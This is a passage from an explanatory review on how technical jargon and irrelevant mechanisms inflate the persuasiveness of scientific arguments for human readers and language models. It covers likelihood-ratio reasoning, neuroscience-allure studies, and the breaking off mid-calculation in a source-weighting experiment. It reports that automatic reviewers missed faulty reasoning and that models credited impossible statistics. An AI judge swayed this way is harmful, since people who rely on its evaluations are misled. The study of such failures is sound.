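# Rhetorical plausibility and evidential support: how technical language misleads language models and human readers of scientific arguments

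## What it means for data to support a claim

A scientific argument uses data to justify accepting a claim about the world. Its rhetorical plausibility is how convincing it sounds. Its evidential support is how much more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. An argument can have plenty of one without the other. Specialist vocabulary, precise figures and confident talk of mechanisms make an argument sound convincing, and readers who are short of time or outside the field often have little else to judge it by. The same concern applies to language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a very large body of earlier writing, which people have begun to use to grade arguments and review papers.

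### Four texts about a seed coating

In an invented example, a company claims that its seed coating raises crop yield by about 0.5 tonnes per hectare, and it runs a field trial with coated seed on some plots and uncoated seed on others. In one version, the coated plots yield 0.5 tonnes per hectare more, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9 (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the measurement well). In the other, the difference is 0.1, with an interval from -0.3 to 0.5, but the company makes the same claim.

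Each version can be written up in two ways, which makes four texts in total. The plain text gives the measured difference and its interval, then states the claim. The technical text adds one sentence: "The gain reflects enhanced rhizosphere auxin signalling." Auxin is a plant hormone that regulates growth, and the rhizosphere is the soil right around the roots, so the sentence is meaningful and could be true, but nobody in the trial measured auxin.

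### Support as a ratio

Many statisticians who write about evidence start from a rule that the philosopher of science Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood. The rule, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, is that evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. The absolute size of either probability doesn't matter, since any exact difference in yield is improbable whatever the coating does.

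For the seed trial, the hypotheses are a true effect of 0.5 and a true effect of zero. Assume that the measurement error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measurement, and here it reaches 0.4, so the standard error $\sigma$ is 0.4/1.96, or about 0.2. The probability density of measuring a difference $x$ when the true effect is $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-(x-\theta)^2/2\sigma^2)$. Dividing the density for $\theta = 0.5$ by the density for $\theta = 0$ gives

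$$\frac{P(x \mid 0.5)}{P(x \mid 0)} = \exp\left(\frac{x^2 - (x-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $x = 0.5$ the top of the fraction is 0.25 and the bottom about 0.083. The exponent is 3.0 and the ratio about 20, so these data favour the claim 20 to 1. With $x = 0.1$ the top is 0.01 minus 0.16, the exponent is -1.8, and the ratio is about one sixth. Those data count against the claim 6 to 1. (The break-even point is a measured difference of 0.25, halfway between the two hypotheses.)

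The auxin sentence is not part of this calculation. The formula uses the measured difference, its error and the two effects being compared, and adding a remark about hormones changes none of them. Even if we count the company's decision to write the sentence as data, its ratio is close to 1, because the company could write it just as easily if the coating did nothing.

The comparison has to be between definite numbers. "The coating works" covers every effect above zero, so the probability of the data under that claim depends on how much weight each possible effect gets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihoodists, who want to judge evidence by objective likelihood ratios alone, consider those weights too subjective to use. The weaker result, a measured difference of 0.1, counts 6 to 1 against an effect of 0.5, but it favours an effect of 0.1 over none by only 1.1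 to 1. The trial therefore gives a reason to doubt the company's claim but almost no information about whether the coating has some small effect.

How much is 20 to 1? *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) gives the benchmarks of the statistician Richard Royall, who counted a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and put the mark for strong evidence at 32. On that scale the first result is fairly strong, and the second falls a little short of fairly strong in the other direction. I wouldn't lean on the labels, though: 

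nobody has shown that such a scale holds everywhere. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), a review of the field, finds no development that would justify a universal one, and Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application, as *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts. The classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood altogether.

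The dispute makes no difference for the four texts. A classical significance test gives a p-value of about 0.014 for the first result and 0.62 for the second, with or without the auxin sentence, because it works from the same inputs. The ratio also doesn't depend on who is reading. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* separates evidence, which is a relation between data and rival hypotheses, from confirmation, which is a change in how strongly a particular person believes a hypothesis. An agronomist and a sceptical farmer may believe quite different things about the coating, but they still have to agree that the ratio is 20 to 1.

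### What a mechanism can add

A serious objection to this is that scientists find a causal claim more credible when they know how the cause would work, and they seem right to. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, argues that establishing such a claim normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. If he is right, a text that offers a mechanism has something the plain text lacks.

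We want a mechanism because correlations can have other explanations. The 20 to 1 ratio assumes that the coated and uncoated plots were otherwise alike. Suppose there was a one in five chance that the coated seed went onto richer ground, which by itself would add 0.5 tonnes. A measured difference of 0.5 tonnes would then turn up fairly often even if the coating were useless, and the ratio would drop from 20 to a little over 3. *Evidence of effectiveness* (Stegenga, 2022) argues more generally that every bias that could have produced a result reduces how much the result confirms the hypothesis. Good evidence that the coating acts on the roots would help against the rich-soil explanation.

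But a proposed mechanism needs evidence. The University of Kent's *What do we need to establish about a mechanism?* (2015), which comes from the side of the debate that values mechanisms, holds that it is often enough to establish that some mechanism exists, but that sometimes its details must be established too, not just hypothesized. The auxin sentence establishes neither the existence of a mechanism nor its details.

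Doctors have harmed patients by mistaking a plausible mechanism for evidence that a treatment works. Some people who survive a heart attack die in the following months from an irregular heartbeat, so doctors reasoned that drugs which suppress irregular heartbeats would save lives. A trial in the 1980s found that patients on the drugs died at a higher rate. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, cites an estimate that these drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. He attributes this mistake to the "aura of acceptability" that a treatment gains when part of its mechanism is known. On his account, even a true description of a mechanism is not evidence, but an inference from the intervention through all the relevant mechanisms to the outcome can be.

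Howick sets two conditions on that inference. Researchers must have established which mechanisms link the intervention to the outcome and how those mechanisms behave under the intervention, and they must allow for bodily mechanisms being complex and working only with some probability. He thinks such reasoning can meet both conditions. Radiotherapy shrinks large goitres (swellings of the thyroid that press on the windpipe), a smaller obstruction lets more air through, and clinical studies had already shown that severe side effects were unlikely. In his view, that was enough to conclude that radiotherapy improves breathing, and a later trial found that it did. For the seed coating, researchers would have to show that the coating changes auxin signalling in field soil, that the change makes plants grow more, and that the extra growth produces more grain.

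Where does a mechanism enter the arithmetic once it does have support? Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new data, gives an answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the data} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the data}.$$

Stegenga places the trial result in the likelihood and knowledge of mechanisms in the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new data arrive. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the company's claim, a probability of 20%. A measured difference of 0.5 raises her odds to 5 to 1, or 83%, and a measured difference of 0.1 lowers them to 1 to 24, or 4%. If separate experiments on auxin had already brought her to even odds, she would end at 95% after a measured 0.5 and 14% after a measured 0.1. So a well-supported mechanism does make the claim more credible, but after a measured 0.1 the claim would remain more likely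 than not only if the mechanism had already brought her above 86%.

Stegenga calls this division of labour a convenient representation that the theorem does not require. One could instead enter the auxin experiments as further data, with a ratio of 4 to 1, and get the same product. An unmeasured mechanism has no experiments to enter in either place. Stegenga also accepts that incomplete knowledge of a mechanism gives little reason to push a prior close to zero or one, though some priors do belong there. For example, when a randomised trial reported that praying for patients years after their hospital stay had shortened the stay, the right response was to go on disbelieving in the effect.

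Philosophers disagree on whether a causal claim needs a mechanism. Howick points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The disagreement hardly matters for the technical texts, since neither side counts merely naming a mechanism as evidence.

### A graph of a paper's reasoning

A real paper has many claims, some of which support others. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, represent this as a graph with four layers. The method describes the experiment, the results are what it produced, the conclusions are what the researchers infer from the results, and the findings sum up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. Arrows run upwards, from the method towards the findings, and represent support. They designed the graph for papers on artificial intelligence and language processing,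 but it also fits the seed trial. The method is the comparison of plots, the result is the measured difference, the conclusion is that the coating added about 0.5 tonnes in this trial, and the finding is that the coating raises yield by that amount.

Their definition of soundness works down the graph:

- A paper is sound only if all its findings are sound.
- A finding is sound if and only if its conclusions are sound and jointly support it.
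- A conclusion is sound if and only if its results are sound and jointly support it.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

They also assume that each set of supporting elements is minimal, meaning that every element in it is necessary, so a single bad arrow leaves the finding above it unsupported. This account is stricter than the likelihood ratio, which treats support as a matter of degree, and it does not specify how strong the support must be for an arrow to count as intact. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if the ratio is used to measure the strength of a single arrow.

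Dycke and Gurevych separate this graph from what makes a paper interesting and persuasive, such as appeals to credibility or emotion, and state that soundness and convincingness are independent. This is best read as a conceptual claim that either property can change while the other stays fixed, as happens across the four seed texts. The two could still be correlated in published work, since careful researchers may well write more expertly too.

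The graph also shows which checks a reader can make mostly from the paper itself. These are whether the results support the conclusions and whether the conclusions support the findings, while judging a method takes background knowledge.

### Broken links and other faults

The link is the inference from the data to the claim, and it is broken when the data do not support the claim. In the seed example, the link is broken in both texts that report a difference of 0.1, including the plain one.

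A claim can be true even when the link between it and the data is broken. If the coating adds 0.5 tonnes, about one trial in forty will still measure 0.1 or less by chance, and a company that announced 0.5 on the strength of such a trial would be right without having shown it. If the coating is useless, about seven trials in a thousand will still measure 0.5 or more, and the argument from such a trial has an intact link but a false claim. Checking an argument is therefore different from looking up whether its claim is true, and a reader who already knows the answer can reach the right verdict without following the inference.

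Fabrication occurs lower in the graph. If the company never planted the plots and made up the 0.5, the step from that figure to the claim looks just as good as it would if the figure were real. Careful reading will not expose the fabrication. Somebody has to check sources outside the paper, either the raw records or the earlier publication from which an author copied an image.

Overstatement is more relevant here, because an overstated claim does have a broken link. Dycke and Gurevych treat over-claiming as a common case of failed support, in which the finding would usually need further conclusions to support it. It differs from other cases in that the data would still support a weaker claim. A company that measured 0.5 on one farm and announced a gain for every cereal on every soil could repair its argument by limiting the claim to that crop and that farm. If it had measured 0.1, limiting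 the claim would not repair the argument, because the data would barely favour even a small benefit over none.

Real cases can be hard to spot because everything in the cited study is true. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, collected health claims that misuse trustworthy papers, including the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine reduced infection with the first SARS coronavirus in cell cultures by up to 90 to 94% at the higher concentrations. To get from this result to the claim, one must assume that people respond as cultured cells do, that hydroxychloroquine acts like chloroquine, and that the virus that causes COVID-19 behaves like its predecessor. A drug can stop a virus in a dish and do nothing for a patient, so the laboratory result would be almost as probable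 if the claim were false. Glockner and colleagues call the true part the accurate premise and the missing step the reasoning gap. They assume that each cited study is trustworthy and that the only error is in the step from study to claim, so their cases exclude fabrication.

### Judges and automatic reviewers

In research on language models, a judge is a model used to accept, reject or score an answer or an argument. Researchers use judges where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Dycke and Gurevych, for instance, used one to check whether the papers they had altered for their experiment met their requirements. An automatic reviewer is a system built on a language model that takes in a whole research paper and produces a review, often with a score. Some use a single model with instructions, some have several models discuss the paper, and some use a model further trained on human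 reviews. Dycke and Gurevych tested all three sorts, on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and other models of that period, and found no significant effect of broken links on the reviews.

A judge of the seed texts should give the same verdict with or without the auxin sentence, and a different verdict when the measured difference drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Both requirements are necessary, because a judge that rejected every text would be unaffected by jargon but would also make no use of the data.

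## How irrelevant technical language affects human readers

Since 2008, psychologists have tested whether irrelevant technical sentences like the one about auxin change people's judgments, mostly using sentences about the brain. Such sentences sway many readers, though usually only slightly, and mostly do not sway readers trained in the relevant field.

The experiments ask readers about satisfaction, felt understanding and belief. Satisfaction is how good an explanation seems. Felt understanding is the reader's sense of having followed a text, or of being able to explain its subject to someone else. Belief is whether the reader accepts the text's claims. These responses can differ. For example, an explanation may satisfy a reader who could not follow it. Most of the evidence concerns satisfaction.

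### Brain science in circular explanations

The psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and her colleagues began this line of work with *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from -3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones were circular and only restated it. Each kind was written with and without irrelevant neuroscience, which made four explanations for each finding.

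One item was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) print a lightly edited version of the added neuroscience in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The passage begins, "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry". Like the auxin sentence, this is meaningful and might be true, but it doesn't explain why people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

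Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. According to Väth and colleagues, all three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones, and the average ratings in the original study were 0.88 for good explanations and -0.28 for circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of them, and it made experts find good explanations less satisfying. Taking a course in the subject did not protect the 22 students, who were more strongly attracted to the irrelevant neuroscience than the novices were.

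All readers in the experiment learn as a fact that people overestimate what others know, and only the explanation of why this happens varies. A circular explanation therefore has a different fault from an argument whose data do not support its claim, because it does not argue from data to a claim at all. The experiment measures how irrelevant science affects the appeal of an explanation, and does not show whether irrelevant science also affects how people judge evidence.

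### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, used a task closer to the way people judge research. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues held mathematics in too much awe. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research reports. He showed them the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

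Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100, and the abstract with the equation came out 4.7 points ahead on average. That is a small effect, about a fifth of the standard deviation of 21 points between participants. It differed a good deal by field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | -1.3 |
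| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. This is fairly safe for the mathematics, science and technology group, where a 95% interval calculated from his figures runs from about -6 to +3 points. The medical group had only 16 people, too few to support the conclusion, and the true effect there could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11.

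Experience in reading research did not help participants discount the equation, which impressed those who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowing some mathematics probably did help, but Eriksson did not test this, and he notes that graduates of different fields may also differ in other ways. He asked only about the quality of the research, so participants impressed by the equation were not necessarily more convinced that a criminal record keeps people out of work.

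### Length, hard words or the brain

The neuroscience versions in the 2008 experiment were longer than the plain ones, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of neuroscience and length. They padded some of the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimmed some of the neuroscience ones, so that each kind had long and short versions. Neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34 on a scale from -3 to +3. Length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34, independently of the neuroscience. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised it from -0.13 to 0.58. Irrelevant neuroscience and padding therefore each raised ratings about a third as much as a good explanation did.

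In a second experiment, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins showed participants a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. Participants picked the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both mentioned it, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. The drop came mainly from undergraduates. Asked for their reasons, one participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", while another complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

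Their third experiment tested whether hard words were responsible. Some readers saw plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others saw "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The two sets of ratings did not differ, and explanations that mentioned the brain in either way did better than explanations that left it out. So readers were responding to the brain more than to jargon. (The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the ratings without neuroscience came from participants in the first experiment, not from people assigned at random alongside the others.)

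Irrelevant neuroscience may make explanations more appealing because people prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, and the brain is one step more basic than the mind. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor tested this hypothesis in an earlier study, which they describe in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018). They ranked six sciences from least to most basic (social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics) and added irrelevant language from the next more basic science to explanations in each field. Readers rated the explanations with the added language higher across the sciences, and the preference was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to psychology. In the 2018 study, 82 people chose methods for investigating various phenomena. They mostly chose methods from the same science or the next more basic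 one, such as chemistry for a question in biology, rather than going straight to physics.

The auxin sentence also moves to a more basic level, from crop yield to plant physiology, so this hypothesis predicts that readers would like it. The hypothesis does not explain the effect of Eriksson's equation, because a model of reaction times does not describe food sharing at a more basic level. Weisberg and colleagues also mention explanations that apply only to psychology and neuroscience. People may think of the mind as separate from the brain and be struck by any evidence that it isn't, or they may doubt that psychology is a science and welcome anything that makes it look like one.

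Brain images were once a popular explanation for why neuroscience persuades readers. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, describe the experiments behind this explanation, published by McCabe and Castel in 2008. Undergraduates read summaries of brain research with a brain image, a bar graph or neither, and only the brain image raised their judgments of scientific credibility. Later researchers mostly could not reproduce this effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the claim that brain images influence readers inordinately. They also objected that an image can convey information, in which case readers would be right to find it persuasive.

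Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins list four studies that failed to reproduce the image effect. One of the four should probably not count because, as *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* points out, it compared different kinds of brain image and had no condition without an image. In a cleaner test, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) compared explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, and with irrelevant neuroscience plus a brain image. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings, but adding the image did not raise them further.

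### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis combined 60 experiments from 28 publications. Väth and colleagues give the total as 13,800 participants. The average effect of irrelevant neuroscience was mild but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it varied substantially between experiments. It was larger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience than when each person saw only one kind, and larger for text than for brain images.

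The effect also depended on what researchers measured. Irrelevant neuroscience had a larger effect on readers' satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they rated the material or on mock jurors' verdicts. Satisfaction ratings therefore tend to overstate how much irrelevant neuroscience changes what people believe.

Väth and colleagues tested a single item, the curse-of-knowledge explanation, on 887 students at a lecture in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version on a scale from -2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored -0.04 without and 0.07 with. Adding neuroscience therefore lowered the good explanation's rating by about half a point and barely raised the circular one's. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students. The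 results from the 22 students of 2008 therefore deserve little weight.

They then ran an online study with all 18 items and 430 people, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to neuroscience lecturers and professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The reported coefficients suggest that it raised ratings about as much as an actual reason did for people with only a high-school diploma, and slightly lowered them for people with a doctorate in neuroscience. These estimates are approximate because they come from a model in which the effect changes by the same amount at every step of the expertise scale.

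Expertise did not make people noticeably better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Even some of the neuroscience academics rated circular explanations two or three out of three. The 2008 study had reported that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones, but Väth and colleagues did not find this. They had planned for 1,000 participants and got fewer than half that many, so they could have missed a modest difference. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations, so an experiment that uses only a few items could easily give an unrepresentative result.

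### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of why irrelevant language satisfies people. It reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when an explanation lacks a step, but that if a technical term appears where the step should be, they assume the term supplies it, even though they don't know what it means.

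The first three experiments had about 730 participants each and used the same three questions: how crystals called wine diamonds form, why crushed candy gives off light, and why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The experiments differed in whether the explanations were circular, minimal or complete. For the candles, the circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. The minimal one mentioned a series of physical, chemical and biological changes that end in uncontrolled replication. The complete one traced the steps from chemicals released into the air to damaged genetic material to cancer.

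Each explanation came in three versions. The first was plain. The second added jargon to the plain text, such as "(specifically, changing base excision repair)", which refers to one way cells repair their DNA. The third replaced some ordinary words with jargon, so it was the same length as the plain version. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for satisfaction and comprehensibility.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain text | Jargon added | Jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility, plain text | Jargon added | Jargon as replacement |
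|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | -0.10* | -0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | -0.02* | -0.31 | 4.82 | -0.60 | -0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | -0.08* | -0.39 | 5.23 | -0.55 | -0.83 |

(The jargon columns give the change from the plain text. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.)

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Even with added jargon, they scored about 3.5, below the 3.9 that a different group of readers gave a plain minimal explanation. Satisfaction and felt understanding diverged most clearly when jargon replaced ordinary words in the circular explanations. Readers found these versions more satisfying than the plain ones but harder to comprehend.

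A fourth experiment, with 1,014 people, tested the idea about gaps directly. Cruz and Lombrozo told participants that an explanation has gaps when it lacks information that a complete one would need, then asked to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon to circular explanations reduced their perceived gaps and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points. For complete explanations, it reduced perceived gaps less and did not raise satisfaction. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, attributed 0.48 points of the gain to the change in perceived gaps and 0.37 to everything else.

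The researchers considered two other reasons why jargon might make circular explanations more satisfying. First, readers might be more satisfied because jargon makes the writer seem like an expert. Readers did credit the writer with more expertise, but they did so for complete explanations too, which jargon did not make more satisfying. Second, readers might have learned something from the terms. To rule this out, the researchers scrambled the letters of the real terms, for example turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis". These meaningless words still raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.4 points, roughly half the gain from real jargon in the previous experiment. Some readers may therefore have learned something from the real terms, or the invented ones may just have looked odd.

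In another experiment, the researchers put the invented jargon in mock social media posts. One group of readers rated a post with jargon, and another group rated a post without it. The gain fell to about 0.3 points. This fits the meta-analysis, where effects were also smaller when different people rated the two kinds of material.

The mediation results are weaker evidence than they may seem because readers rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other on the same page, and a general liking for the text could have shifted both answers. Better support comes from experiments in which jargon gave circular explanations less of an advantage after people had to answer a question about the subject or explain it themselves.

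The gap-filling account fits the neuroscience experiments only partly. It predicts that irrelevant language should help poor explanations more than good ones. The original 2008 results show this pattern, but the results of Väth and colleagues do not, nor does the best-fitting model in the 2015 experiment on length. Perhaps even the good explanations in those experiments left a gap that neuroscience seemed to fill, since they were only a sentence or two of psychology. But Cruz and Lombrozo's minimal explanations also had gaps, and jargon did not help them. Eriksson's results are also hard to explain this way, because his abstracts were not circular. Gap-filling is a good explanation of how jargon helps circular texts, but some of the other results probably depend on the pull of a more basic science or the prestige of mathematics.

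### When jargon puts readers off

Cruz and Lombrozo review other studies, many by Bullock, Scharrer and their respective colleagues, in which readers found scientific texts less comprehensible when they contained jargon. This held across types of explanation and sources, and for both controversial and uncontroversial subjects. Researchers usually attribute the effect to the difficulty of processing rare words.

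Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that three design differences could explain why the two sets of results conflict. Researchers who found that jargon helps mostly used poor explanations, asked about satisfaction and added jargon to the text. Those who found that it hurts mostly used fairly complete explanations, asked about comprehensibility and replaced ordinary words with jargon. The three experiments in the table above varied all of these.

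All three differences matter. Whether jargon can raise satisfaction depends on how complete the explanation is. The choice of question matters because even jargon that satisfies readers never made a text easier to follow. The third difference had a similar effect at every level of completeness. Texts in which jargon replaced other words scored about 0.3 points lower on satisfaction than texts in which jargon was added, and between 0.3 and 0.4 points lower on comprehensibility. Replacement removes words that readers understood. Some of the difference in satisfaction may also be due to length, since the texts with added jargon were longer and padding alone raised ratings in the 2015 experiment.

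Adding jargon to a sound explanation therefore makes it harder to follow and no more satisfying, though jargon can make an empty explanation seem better.

Comprehensibility ratings do not capture how well people think they could explain something themselves. In one of the later experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people how good an explanation they could write after reading a circular one. People expected to do better after reading a version with jargon than after reading a plain one. Among participants whose explanations passed a quality check, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. A new group of readers rated the explanations that contained jargon higher than those written after a plain text, but did not rate the ones that had dropped the jargon clearly higher.

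Among people who dropped the jargon, self-ratings made before writing were unrelated to the ratings their explanations later received (a correlation of 0.06, compared with about 0.15 for the others). This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. On average, people underestimated how good their explanations were, whatever they had read, although the researchers had predicted that jargon would make them overestimate.

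### Satisfaction is not belief

Jargon may make a circular explanation seem better to readers and yet leave them feeling less able to decide whether it is true. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, participants also rated how confident they were in deciding whether the claim was correct, and whether they would want an expert's advice first. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, a conference abstract about the same experiments, reports that jargon lowered confidence and made people more inclined to consult an expert, however complete the explanation was.

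Deferring to technical language can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a reader can treat a term she doesn't know as a placeholder for something that specialists understand, and they regard the extra deference as arguably a benefit. They also cite a risk of plain language. Scharrer and colleagues found that text without jargon makes people more confident in their own understanding, even though laypeople are often badly placed to judge a scientific claim alone. Whether deference helps depends on whom the reader defers to. If she asks an independent expert, the expert may find the flaws in a bad argument, but if she defers to the person who wrote it, the jargon has helped to mislead her.

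Readers' existing opinions can also strongly affect how they judge a study. Scurich and Shniderman gave 150 people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study of violent offenders. Both versions of the article described the same method, but in one the researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it does not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought more highly of the study when its conclusion favored their side. A second experiment with 149 people, about abortion and whether a fetus feels pain, found the same pattern.

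Every article in these experiments contained neuroscience, so the experiments cannot show whether brain scans are more persuasive than other evidence. They do show that people don't simply accept whatever a brain scan is supposed to prove. Few people have strong opinions about the curse of knowledge, so irrelevant science may well influence readers more on that subject than in an argument about the death penalty.

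The seed-coating argument differs from the explanations in these experiments because its weakness is in the data. Cruz and Lombrozo think readers might also let jargon make up for weak evidence, as long as they assume the jargon is legitimate and relevant. They did not test this, because their poor explanations were poor for giving no reason, and none drew a conclusion that its data contradicted.

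## Which technical language raises a source's weight with language models

Eriksson's readers gave credit to an equation unrelated to the research they were judging. Language models seem to be more selective. In the most detailed experiment so far, they gave a source much more weight when it described a method that suited its question, but little more when it used jargon from an unrelated kind of analysis. When the method suited the question, however, impossible statistics often increased the source's weight too. The experiment used workplace messages about business and public health, so it does not show directly how models read scientific papers.

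### Earlier tests

Researchers began with sentences that sound deep but mean nothing. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and five other models rate the profoundness of 30 such sentences, taken from an earlier study of people, on a scale of 1 to 5. (The paper's example is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us.") GPT-4's ratings averaged 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. However, GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational sentences by about as much, so it may simply have been a generous rater. Showing it a few rated examples brought its scores for the meaningless sentences close to human ones, but asking it to reason step by step did not.

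A year later, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found little sign that technical language makes models more likely to follow a text. They gave GPT-4, LLaMA-2 Chat and other models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with two web passages that supported opposite answers, and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Rewriting a passage in technical language or adding scientific references either made no difference or made the models follow it less often. Adding an opening line that repeated the question made them follow it more often. The models' ratings of how convincing a passage was on its own had little to do with which passage they followed when given two.

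These rewrites changed how a passage sounded without asking whether the technical language suited the subject. The next experiment varied exactly that.

### A group chat with one dissenter

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave language models the role of an assistant in a workplace group chat. Four sources report different figures for the same quantity, and the last message asks the assistant for its best estimate. The experiment has three domains:

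- In venture capital, investors want to know what percentage of its customers a company keeps.
- In marketing, a team wants to know how much revenue a campaign earned per dollar of advertising.
- In public health, a county wants to know what percentage of its residents have a disease.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Qwen3 32B, and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

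In the venture capital chat, a senior partner offers a gut feeling, a colleague passes on a bank's figure and another from one of the company's customers, and an analyst reports the result of a churn model, which estimates how many customers a company loses. Only the wording of the analyst's message matters for the main comparison. It has six levels:

- a bare claim, which mentions the churn model and gives the figure;
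- a fitting method without statistics ("18 months of Salesforce data, 2,400 accounts, Bonferroni-corrected across customer segments");
- the same fitting method with a valid 95% interval, such as 72 to 78%;
- the same fitting method with an impossible interval, such as 74.97 to 75.03%, and a minute p-value;
- an unfitting method ("normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment") with a statistic called R²;
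- the same unfitting method without the statistic.

The unfitting methods are real procedures that do not suit the task. For example, R² measures how well a statistical model accounts for variation in the data, and a high value does not show that an overall retention rate of 75% is accurate. In public health, the unfitting message describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which estimates the effect of a change by comparing groups before and after it. The county wants to know how common the disease is now.

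Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources reported high or low figures, whether sources had conflicts of interest, and whether the first speaker sounded senior. That made 2,304 combinations per domain, and they ran each one 20 times on each model. The clearest comparisons come from chats in which the analyst is alone against the other three.

### How to measure a source's weight

The researchers adapted a measure from studies of how people take advice. They call it the Source Preference Index, and it gives the distance the model's estimate has moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

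$$\text{source weight} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{source's value} - \text{consensus}}$$

The consensus is the average of the other sources. In one chat, those sources put retention at 85, 82 and 80%, so the consensus is about 82, and the analyst puts it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5, the weight is

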